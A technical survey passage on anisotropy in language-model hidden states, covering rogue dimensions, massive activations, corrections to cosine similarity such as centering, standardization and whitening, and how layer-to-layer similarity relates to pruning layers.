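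Early layers are much less affected in GPT-2 and XLNet. Deleting one coordinate leaves $r^2$ above 0.98 in GPT-2's first three layers and above 0.9 in XLNet's first five. In BERT, $r^2$ falls to 0.58 by layer 2, and in RoBERTa it is about 0.5 at layer 1. Raw cosine is therefore safer in the early layers of some models, but researchers need to check this for each model.

Some of the published $r^2$ values for RoBERTa and XLNet are probably a copying error. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the test with Euclidean distance, and their results for these two models match the cosine results to three decimals in every layer, which is very unlikely for two different measures. The BERT and GPT-2 values do differ between the measures. XLNet's 0.028 is still plausible, because Timkey and van Schijndel also report that its last layer has a coordinate with exceptionally high variance, which still drives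 the scores after centering.

They conclude that anisotropy is an artifact of a few coordinates rather than a global property of the space. After they removed the top five, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. That supports most of the conclusion, but 0.25 is still about seven standard deviations above the mean for random directions in 768 dimensions. A smaller offset evidently remains in the other coordinates of at least some layers.

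### Do the models need these coordinates?

Cosine similarity can depend mainly on a few coordinates, called rogue dimensions, that have little effect on a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers of each model and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the rogue dimensions hardly changed the predictions. The gap between a dimension's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but far less than its share of the cosine would suggest.

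A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity but barely affect the model's output, because cosine uses its raw value while the model multiplies it by learned weights. If the coordinate's gain in the final normalization or its weights in the unembedding matrix are tiny, even a huge value has little effect on the logits. If its unembedding weights are the same for all tokens, it adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels this contribution.

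Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, seem to have found the opposite. They looked for coordinates at which both the gain and the bias of a layer's final LayerNorm were at least three standard deviations from the mean, in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, the 12-layer version, has two such coordinates. Setting their gains and biases to zero in every layer changed only 48 of about 110 million parameters, but raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing two random coordinates instead gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, zeroing the coordinates that met the criteria raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

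The two studies intervened in different places, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the coordinates in every layer, so each layer received input already damaged by earlier interventions. When they zeroed them in BERT's last layer alone, the model worked about as well as before, and the loss grew as they included more of the earlier layers. Timkey and van Schijndel changed a single layer near the output. Both results make sense if BERT's layers use these coordinates for their own computations but the output step makes little use of them. BERT can also learn to work without the coordinates. Zeroing both coordinates before fine-tuning the model on a task lowered scores by at most 2.9 points on any task, whereas zeroing them afterwards lowered scores by up to 44 points.

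GPT-2 fits this pattern less well. Zeroing one coordinate throughout a larger version of the model raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but zeroing six increased its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more than 300-fold. Testing coordinates one at a time can therefore miss their combined effect.

In newer models, even the output step often depends on coordinates with extreme values. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layers of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. Zeroing all 38 in Qwen-14B cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number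 of random coordinates changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But OPT-13B lost only 0.2 points without its outliers and Gemma-9B only 0.4, so how much these coordinates matter depends on the model.

In five of the eight models, the outlier coordinates consistently raise the logits of common words. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", its 36 outlier coordinates still add about 5 to the logit of "the", as they do when the model predicts "the". The other 5,084 coordinates have to outweigh this contribution for the model to predict "States". A near-constant contribution can be essential for good predictions without showing how two tokens differ, so a coordinate's importance to the model doesn't justify letting it dominate a similarity score.

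### Massive activations

The coordinates discussed so far are extreme for many tokens, but others are extreme at only a handful. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called these extreme values massive activations. They loosely defined a massive activation as a single number in a hidden state that exceeds 100 in magnitude and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

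In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in two coordinates, at the first token of the text and at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token. Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and several other models also have them at further punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". Massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer, stay almost constant through the middle of the network, and shrink in the last few layers.

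Massive activations differ from rogue dimensions that are large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them were the dimensions with massive activations. The categories can overlap, though, because a few very large values give a dimension a large variance. A dimension that is 3,000 at the first of 128 tokens and 0 at the other 127 has a standard deviation of about 264.

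Massive activations at the first token can't change the average cosine much, because with inputs of 128 tokens, only about 30 of 500,000 random pairs would consist of two first tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found that such pairs have a cosine above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but tokens at other positions still averaged around 0.6. Measures based on squared length are far more sensitive to massive activations. A single first token with a very long vector can make the hidden states of a whole text appear to lie along one direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) connects this effect to compression in the middle layers.

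Like the push toward common words, massive activations are important but nearly constant. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in one early layer of LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set them to their averages over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%, so removing the variation between texts made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations serve as a bias for attention, because later tokens direct much of their attention to the tokens that carry them (a pattern known as an attention sink) and receive nearly the same update from them each time. A small GPT-2 that they trained with explicit bias terms in its attention blocks developed no massive activations and performed equally well.

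### The layer where they arise

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations to one early layer in each of ten models, ranging from layer 2 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B to layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they studied in detail, the first token's hidden state is about as long as the other tokens' until layer 7. In that layer, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block amplifies the first token much more than the rest, and the feed-forward block then enlarges it enormously. The residual stream carries the result to later layers. Removing the RMSNorm from this layer shrank the massive activation but did not eliminate it. When they removed the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded later.

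From then on, the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction whatever the text is about. The hidden states of the first tokens in two texts, or of one first token at two middle layers, should therefore have a high cosine even without any similarity in content.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, offer a more specific mechanism. The feed-forward block in the models they studied computes

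$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If one coordinate of $h$ has a large value $x$, both factors in the brackets grow in proportion to $x$, so the output grows with $x^2$. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the input for the first token has a value of about 8.8 in coordinate 894 and less than 2 in all others. The weights attached to that coordinate send nearly all of its effect through one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and that column is itself concentrated in a few coordinates. The output reaches magnitudes of around 400.

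Mao and colleagues then fed random vectors into the block. Moving the largest value into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, while moving it into either of two other coordinates did not. They found a similar trigger coordinate in five more models, at a different position in each.

The random vectors show that a large value in this coordinate is sufficient, but it is less clear whether one is necessary. Mao and colleagues also overwrote coordinate 894 for the first token and measured how much attention later tokens paid to that token. The share stayed near 89% for every value above −2.5, a range that includes the values they report for ordinary tokens. It fell to about 46% only below −7.5. So either the massive activation persists without a large value in the trigger coordinate, or the attention sink depends less closely on the massive activation than Mao and colleagues assume.

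Massive activations may not always originate in a single layer. Shi and colleagues locate the jump in activation size at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but Mao and colleagues find it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model derived from Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because they use different criteria. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations in Qwen2 7B and the smaller Pythia 410M build up in more than one stage. The evidence that massive activations start early, in a feed-forward block, is much stronger than the evidence for any particular layer.

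### Position, punctuation and word frequency

Rogue dimensions that vary between tokens often depend on simple properties of the text. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate at each layer. In all four of their models, it responded strongly to periods, to the first position in the input, or to both. The values often formed two clusters, one for a single token type or position. A raw cosine can therefore be high because both tokens are periods, or low because only one is.

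In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied the two BERT coordinates that Kovaleva and colleagues had identified. In both, the magnitude of a token's value correlated with how common the token was in the training data, far more than in random coordinates. The correlation was strongest in layers 4 to 6 for one coordinate and in the first layers for the other. Tokens with large values in these coordinates also tended to receive attention from most other tokens.

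To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three versions of a smaller BERT. They trained two on normal text, and removing each one's worst outlier cut accuracy on a language-inference test from 79.6% to 66.9% and from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third, they replaced many common words with rare ones to flatten the frequency distribution, and removing its worst outlier cut accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%. This supports a causal role for frequency, but Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the altered text also produces a worse model, which may have less accuracy to lose. They attribute the outliers partly to BERT's very common separator token, but this fits poorly with the results from normal text, where the version with about a tenth as many separators lost more accuracy.

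The direction of the frequency effect also varies between models. Removing the outliers makes BERT predict common words more often but makes Pythia-12B predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. They studied the last layer of decoders and the frequency of the word the model is about to predict, while the correlations in BERT involve the frequency of the word it has just read. A frequency effect found in one model's rogue dimensions may therefore be absent or reversed in another's.

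## What do centering, standardization and other corrections remove?

A coordinate with a large constant value raises every cosine score, while a coordinate with a large variance can decide which pairs score highest. Several common corrections deal with only one of these problems. Four invented hidden states with three coordinates each show the difference:

| Word | Hidden state | After centering | After standardization |
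|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (21, 19, 5) | (1, −1, 5) | (1, −1, 1) |
| dog | (21, 19, −5) | (1, −1, −5) | (1, −1, −1) |
| run | (19, 21, 5) | (−1, 1, 5) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| walk | (19, 21, −5) | (−1, 1, −5) | (−1, 1, −1) |

The first two coordinates separate animals from verbs, on top of an offset of 20. The last coordinate varies far more, for a reason unrelated to meaning, such as position in the text. Under a good measure of meaning, "cat" should be closer to "dog" than to either verb.

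| Correction | cat–dog | cat–run | cat–walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw cosine) | 0.940 | 0.995 | 0.935 |
| Subtracting the random-pair average | −0.017 | 0.039 | −0.022 |
| Centering | −0.852 | 0.852 | −1 |
| Standardization | 0.333 | −0.333 | −1 |
| Centering and removing the top component | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Subtracting the random-pair average

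The simplest correction leaves the vectors alone and adjusts the score, as Ethayarajh did for a word's self-similarity:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*_\ell(w) = \mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w) - A_\ell$$

where $A_\ell$ is the layer's random-pair average. This makes layers with different baselines easier to compare. Within a layer, every score falls by the same amount, so the ranking can't change, and "cat" is still closest to "run" in the example.

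The subtraction also lowers the maximum. Identical vectors now score $1 - A_\ell$, which is 0.4 when the baseline is 0.6 but only 0.01 when the baseline is 0.99. An adjusted score near zero can therefore mean that the layer had no room for a higher one. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses $1-\mu$ as a denominator, where $\mu$ is the random-pair average for a given model and layer:

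$$\frac{\cos(a,b)-\mu}{1-\mu}$$

Dividing by one minus the baseline after subtracting it restores the maximum to 1. Without this step, the maximum would be below 0.10 for several of the Qwen models in that study, which have baselines above 0.90. But at a baseline of 0.95, the division multiplies every difference by 20, including differences that come from sampling error.

### Centering

Centering changes the vectors themselves by subtracting the layer's mean vector $m$, so $\cos(a,b)$ becomes $\cos(a-m,\,b-m)$. If the example had only its first two coordinates, centering would solve the problem completely. The cat–dog cosine would stay at 1, and the cat–run cosine would fall from 0.995 to −1. With the last coordinate included, centering still removes the offset, but cat–run scores 0.852 and cat–dog −0.852. The last coordinate has a mean of 0, so centering leaves it unchanged, and after centering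 it makes up 25 of the 27 units of each vector's squared length.

An average cosine near zero after centering does not show that the remaining spread is isotropic. Centering makes the vectors sum to zero, and when $n$ vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average cosine over distinct pairs is always $-1/(n-1)$. That is −1/3 for four vectors and practically 0 for thousands. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that the average cosine between cluster centers of hidden states from layer 6 of Pythia-160m fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after centering. This drop is good evidence that an offset had inflated the original scores.

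Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT with a penalty on the average cosine between hidden states. The penalty pushed the mean hidden state toward zero, largely by changing a single coordinate, but the last layer remained far from isotropic. It scored between 0.004 and 0.007 on their small-sample version of IsoScore, where 1 is isotropic.

Centering can still make a similarity analysis more informative. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) tested how well several predictors explain the cosine similarities between words' hidden states. Centering the hidden states raised the share of variance they explained from 0.503 to 0.587 on average. Most of this gain had little to do with the behavioral data that the study was about. A baseline with only lexical similarity and agreement among models rose from 0.493 to 0.569, so the behavioral data's contribution grew from 0.010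 to 0.018.

### Rescaling coordinates and removing directions

Standardization centers the vectors and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After standardization, every coordinate has a variance of 1 and contributes equally to the average squared length. In the example, the last coordinate shrinks from ±5 to ±1, and the cat–dog similarity rises above the cat–run similarity. The cat–dog similarity is still only 0.333 because the irrelevant coordinate is one of just three, rather than one of 768 as it would be in a model with that many coordinates.

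Standardization treats each coordinate separately, so it doesn't remove the correlations between them. If 100 of 768 standardized coordinates always rise and fall together, their shared direction still holds 100/768, or 13%, of the variance. Standardization also scales up coordinates that hardly vary, so a coordinate that contains mostly noise gets as much weight as any other.

Principal components avoid the dependence on individual coordinates. They are perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, ordered by how much the centered data vary along them. "All-but-the-top", which Mu and Viswanath proposed for static word vectors, removes the mean and the first $k$ of these directions:

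$$x' = (x-m) - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(u_i\cdot(x-m)\big)\,u_i$$

They suggested setting $k$ to one hundredth of the dimension, about 7 for a 768-dimensional model. In the example, the top component is exactly the irrelevant coordinate, so removing it recovers the ideal scores. But the method selects directions by variance alone, so it would have removed meaning if meaning had varied more than position.

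*Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2023) gives a version of the formula that multiplies $u_i$ by $u_i\cdot x$ instead of $u_i\cdot(x-m)$. That version leaves every vector with the same value, $-u_i\cdot m$, along each removed direction. When a rogue dimension has both a large mean and a large variance, this creates a new shared offset.

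Whitening goes further and equalizes the variance in all directions:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-m)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. It removes the offset, the unequal variances and all the correlations. In the example, the two meaning coordinates always move in opposite directions, so whitening counts them as one direction with the same weight as the irrelevant coordinate. Cat–dog and cat–run then both score 0. (The example varies in only two directions, so the calculation ignores the third.)

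Whitening also needs far more tokens than dimensions. With no more tokens than dimensions, and no exact dependencies among the centered vectors except that they sum to zero, it gives every pair the same cosine, $-1/(n-1)$, and destroys all information about which tokens are alike. Rudman and Eickhoff describe a related problem in estimating isotropy, and stabilize the covariance matrix $\Sigma_X$ of a small sample by mixing it with $\Sigma_S$, the matrix from a much larger one:

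$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S$$

The same mixture would make whitening more stable, at the cost of less exact equalization.

### Ranks instead of values

Rank correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and then computes an ordinary correlation, so it needs no mean or variance from a corpus. If the largest coordinate in a 768-dimensional vector is 3,000, its rank is 768, only one above the rank of the next largest coordinate.

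In the example, rank correlation gives cat–dog a score of 1 and the other two pairs 0.5. This order is right, but the average over all pairs is 0.67 because the last coordinate is the smallest in every vector, and rank correlation still counts this shared pattern as similarity. It therefore needs a null baseline too. Subtracting each vector's own average coordinate, as ordinary correlation does, does not replace centering. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found that this subtraction changed cosine's agreement with reference labels by at most 0.0002.

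Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. Nine encoders had more than 1% of their variance in a single coordinate. On these, rank correlation beat cosine by an average of 0.053 in agreement with the labels, while on the other ten no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. The gain from the best alternative to cosine correlated more strongly with the largest coordinate's share of the variance (linear correlation of 0.95) than with the average random-pair cosine (0.69). This is expected if an offset mostly shifts all scores while a high-variance coordinate reorders them. Without GPT-2, an extreme case, the 0.95 correlation falls to 0.91.

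### Leaving out the first token

Massive activations at the first token call for a separate step, because they distort the mean and standard deviation that the other corrections use. Take again the coordinate that is 3,000 at the first of 128 tokens and 0 at the rest. Its mean is about 23.4, so centering gives the 127 ordinary tokens a value of −23.4 each. If the other 767 coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, the average cosine between ordinary tokens was 0 before centering. Afterwards it is about

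$$\frac{23.4^2}{23.4^2+767} \approx 0.42$$

Here centering creates a shared offset of −23.4 in one coordinate for almost every token. Standardization would shrink that offset to −0.09, but it would also divide any real variation among the ordinary tokens in that coordinate by 264. Computing the mean and standard deviation without the first token avoids both problems.

Excluding only the first token isn't always enough, because some models also have massive activations at periods, line breaks or common words. Excluding tokens with extreme values is safer than excluding a fixed position. The analysis then covers only the remaining tokens, so this method would be a poor choice for studying how the model uses attention sinks.

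### Agreement with human judgments

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four corrections against people's ratings of how similar or related two words are. The ratings came from four datasets (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500) with 4,577 word pairs in total. To get one vector per word, they averaged the word's hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. At every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, they computed the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, then averaged it over the datasets.

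- Standardization worked best overall. It improved on raw cosine at every layer except the early layers of BERT.
- Removing the mean and the top seven components usually helped, but the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly with people. Removing only one component worked better in RoBERTa, while no number of components significantly helped in GPT-2's last layer.
- Centering alone gave substantial gains in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.
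- Rank correlation helped at every layer of every model, though often less than standardization or removing components.

Centering failed in those last layers for the same reason as in the four-word example. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Centering removes the 180 but not the coordinate's high variance. In both models, one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar after centering.

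GPT-2's failure after the top components are removed is harder to explain, because those components should include any coordinate with such a large variance. Standardization also puts all the remaining coordinates on the same scale, which may be the correction GPT-2's last layer needs.

After correction, the later layers agreed with the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. This is strong evidence that the last layers contain information about word meaning that raw cosine obscured. The test is weaker evidence about individual hidden states, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of the effect of context. Subtracting the random-pair average from every score would not have changed any result, because the test measures only the order of the pairs.

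### A higher correlation for the wrong comparison

An outside standard can also mislead if it mixes several comparisons. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether Mistral-7B represents demographic groups as further apart when their survey answers differ more. Each of the 169 groups is defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and the groups fall into six types according to which attributes define them. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the cosine distance between the hidden states of short descriptions of the groups, and the distance between the groups' answers in Pew Research Center surveys. The model's score is the rank correlation between the two distances.

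The hidden states had a large offset, with a mean vector 0.95 times as long as the average hidden state. The offset formula then implies an average cosine of about $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, which fits the median cosine distance of 0.10 at layer 17. Robbani subtracted the mean of all the groups and recomputed the correlations at that layer:

| Groups compared | Raw | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| All types pooled | 0.185 | 0.301 |
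| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The pooled correlation rose by 0.116, but the correlation within each of the three types Robbani tested fell. He attributes the pooled gain to a better match of scale between types. If the pooled figure covers every pair of the 169 groups, about five in six pairs compare groups of different types, such as Asian Hindus with young Democrats. A correction can then raise the pooled correlation by moving whole types closer together or further apart, even if it makes the order within each type worse.

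Robbani did not adopt centering because his question was about the order within types. The drops are small, and the age and party comparison includes only 18 groups, so the result is weak evidence that centering damages such comparisons in general. It is much better evidence that a pooled score is a poor basis for choosing a correction.

### Which texts should supply the mean?

"The mean" of a layer depends on the texts that go into it. Suppose the data contain several groups, such as languages or topics, and group $g$ has its own mean $m_g$. Subtracting the overall mean $m$ leaves each vector in the group with a shared offset of $m_g - m$. If $s_g^2$ is the mean squared distance from the group's own mean, two unrelated tokens from this group still have an average cosine of about

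$$\frac{\|m_g-m\|^2}{\|m_g-m\|^2+s_g^2}$$

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracks average embeddings from populations of AI agents over time. Subtracting the overall mean lowered the cosine between neighboring time points from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. Some similarity remained even between time points far apart, which the study suggests could be because April and May had slightly different centers.

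Subtracting a separate mean for each group would remove that remainder, but it would also remove any difference between the group means. In the four-word example, subtracting the animal mean from the animals and the verb mean from the verbs leaves only the irrelevant coordinate. Comparing groups therefore requires a common mean, though separate means make sense for comparisons within a group.

The effect of centering also depends on how the mean is weighted. If a researcher takes a mean that counts every token type equally, as Adler and colleagues did, and subtracts it from the vectors of tokens in running text, those vectors keep an offset equal to the difference between the running-text mean and the subtracted mean.

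Centering needs much less data than corrections based on variances and covariances. If the mean is estimated from $n$ independent, representative tokens, its average squared error is $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the average squared distance of tokens from the true mean. Subtracting this estimate from new tokens leaves an average cosine between them of only about $1/(n+1)$, or 0.07 for $n = 14$.

Lyu and colleagues wanted to identify which of two paraphrases was more complex, formal or figurative. For each property, they took seven pairs of words or phrases, such as "help" and "assist", averaged the differences between their vectors, and compared new texts with the average. To keep the method lightweight, they estimated the mean, standard deviations and principal components from only those 14 words and phrases. Fourteen centered vectors can vary in at most 13 directions, so removing the top 7 components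 (or 10 in the larger models) probably takes out much of the contrast that the pairs were meant to define.

Lyu and colleagues got mixed results. When they averaged the scores of a text's tokens and used a single layer, standardization raised accuracy on words and short phrases from 86.2% to 90.4% for complexity and from 68.7% to 74.1% for formality. On full sentences it lowered accuracy for all three properties, and accuracy for figurative language fell from 72.9% to 68.3%. Removing components raised accuracy for formality in short texts to 76.6% but lowered it for complexity to 80.3%. They suspect that the small sample limited the benefits. The statistics came from words and phrases, so it isn't surprising that they suited sentences less well.

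### Do the removed directions carry information?

A direction with a large variance may contain what a researcher wants to measure. For example, some rogue dimensions in BERT follow word frequency, and removing them would be a mistake in a study of frequency. In Parupudi's experiments, the effect of removing the top ten components depended on the encoder. It raised cosine's agreement with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 on the nine encoders with a dominant coordinate. On the other ten it lowered agreement by 0.014, so their top components contained some useful information.

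Parupudi also removed ten random directions as a control. On the nine affected encoders, this reduced the advantage of the best alternative measure over cosine by only 10%, compared with 87% for removing the top ten components. The improvement therefore came from removing the top components specifically. Those components may also hold some useful information, because a direction can be informative and still distort cosine more than it helps.

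Other evidence comes from models that handle many languages. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models and trained classifiers to recognize a token's language from its hidden state. In the affected layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two principal components held at least 98% of the variance. A classifier that saw only these components performed at chance, while one that saw everything else was 96% to 99% accurate. Removing the top components would therefore have kept nearly all the information about language, and keeping only those components, as one popular method does, discards it. (Massive activations could produce such a concentration, but Holmström and colleagues did not test this explanation.)

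Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B were highly anisotropic, with average random-pair cosines of 0.99. They were also the best of the representative models at transferring a task from English to other languages, with scores of 0.67 and 0.65. OPT-6.7B, a mostly English model, also had an average cosine of 0.99 but scored only 0.41. High anisotropy is evidently compatible with both good and poor transfer. Holmström and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Ait-Saada and Nadif, which found that anisotropy had little effect on how useful sentence vectors were for text clustering.

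Rudman and Eickhoff make a stronger claim, that anisotropy helps. They fine-tuned three BERT-type models on nine tasks with an extra term in the training loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,(1-\mathrm{IsoScore}^*)$$

A positive $\lambda$ rewards isotropy and a negative one rewards anisotropy. With a negative $\lambda$, the models beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and did worse in five. No gain exceeded 1.3 points, and many were within the variation between random seeds. Rudman and Eickhoff also chose $\lambda$ from several values, which gave their method more chances at a good result than ordinary fine-tuning had. More isotropy tended to lower performance, which supports their claim, but they acknowledge that fine-tuning can't show whether isotropy would harm a model that had it from the start of training.

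None of these results justifies using raw cosine. Anisotropy can be harmless or even useful to the model and still make cosine scores misleading, because cosine has no learned weights. Standardization is a sensible default for comparing ordinary tokens within a layer, if there is enough representative text to estimate the means and standard deviations. If a finding appears only after one particular correction, the directions it removed need closer examination.

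## When is the similarity between two layers more than a baseline effect?

Comparing one token's hidden states at two layers requires a different baseline from comparing two tokens at one layer. The later hidden state is a running sum that includes the earlier one, so the two are always related, and the average similarity of random pairs is a poor baseline. A more useful baseline is the similarity the two states would have if the later layer had added something unrelated to its input.

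### Adjacent layers are similar by construction

Suppose a layer receives the hidden state $h$ and adds the update $F$. Let $r$ be the length of $F$ relative to $h$, and $c$ the cosine between them. Then

$$\cos(h,\,h+F) = \frac{1+rc}{\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}}$$

Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so an unrelated update has a $c$ of about 0 and the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. If a layer added pure noise 0.3 times as long as the hidden state ($r = 0.3$), the similarity would still be $1/\sqrt{1.09} \approx 0.96$. The score depends only on $r$ and $c$, so an update that supplies the correct answer gets the same score as noise with the same values.

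*FoldGPT* (2024) infers from cosines above 0.9 that most intermediate layers play a "minimal role" in passing on information. By the same formula, though, an orthogonal update can be 0.48 times as long as the hidden state and still give a cosine of 0.9. The "idle" layers in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* have similarities above 95%, which allows an orthogonal update up to 0.33 times as long as the hidden state.

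A claim about a group of layers needs a measurement across the whole group, because small changes between adjacent layers add up. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the idle group consists of ten consecutive layers on two of the four datasets in that study. If each layer has a cosine of 0.95 with the next and all the updates are orthogonal to one another, the cosine from one end of the group to the other is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, an angle of 53 degrees. Real updates need not be orthogonal, and *FoldGPT* reports cosines above 0.8 across several consecutive layers in LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma-2B.

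The baseline also rises with depth. Most large language models are pre-norm, which means that each block normalizes its input but adds its output to the unnormalized running sum. The sum tends to grow from layer to layer, and the updates don't automatically grow with it. Suppose that the embedding and all updates have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, counting from 0, is then $\sqrt{\ell+1}$ times as long as one update, and its cosine with the next hidden state is

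$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell+1}{\ell+2}}$$

Suppose the embedding and every layer's update are orthogonal to one another and have equal norm. The cosine similarity between layer l's input and output is then √(l/(l+1)), which is 0.71 for the first layer, 0.953 for the tenth and 0.985 for the 32nd. With a threshold of 0.95, every layer from the tenth onward would be labeled idle, although all layers contribute equally to the final sum. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu et al., 2024) observed that layers in pre-norm models tend to have more similar inputs and outputs, and concluded that the deep layers of these models might not play a critical role. The example shows that deep layers can have high similarity even when they contribute as much as early ones.

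An offset that persists from one layer to the next raises the score further. If a hidden state has an offset of length 3 and a token-specific part of length 1, an orthogonal update of length 1 leaves the cosine at 0.953. If the update averages to zero over tokens, centering both layers lowers the cosine to 0.71, because the update is as long as the token-specific part that remains.

Departures from this baseline are informative. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between hidden states in seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Deeper layers were generally more similar to their neighbors than early ones, as the equal-update example predicts. But contrary to that example, groups of layers that included the last one usually had the largest or nearly the largest angles. The last layer evidently changes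 the hidden state far more than its position alone would suggest.

### What happens when researchers remove layers?

Gromov and colleagues argue that similarity should nevertheless predict which layers can be removed from a model. If a layer makes only a small update, deleting it changes the next layer's input slightly, so the next layer should compute almost the same result. The difference passes through all the remaining layers, so deleting an early layer should do more damage than deleting a late one. This argument assumes that small differences in input don't greatly change the output of later layers, which cosine similarity can't establish.

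To test it, they deleted the block of $n$ consecutive layers with the smallest angle between its input and output. They then usually fine-tuned the shortened model briefly to repair the damage, a step they call healing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed fairly flat at first and then fell abruptly to chance (25%). The drop came after they had deleted 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

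Even after healing, however, next-token prediction loss rose steadily with each layer they deleted, and any amount of pruning hurt performance on GSM8K (math word problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). Many deep layers were therefore unnecessary for answering multiple-choice knowledge questions but still contributed to these other tasks.

Men and colleagues ranked layers by a score they call Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine between a layer's input and output:

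$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\cos(h_\ell(t),\,h_{\ell+1}(t))\big]$$

They deleted the lowest-ranked layers without any retraining. In Llama2-7B, deleting about 27% of the parameters this way lowered the average score on 13 tests from 47.8 to 41.2, but the tests differed enormously:

| Test | Task | Full model | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a text | 71.6 | 74.7 |
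| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| XSum | Writing a summary | 19.4 | 0.7 |

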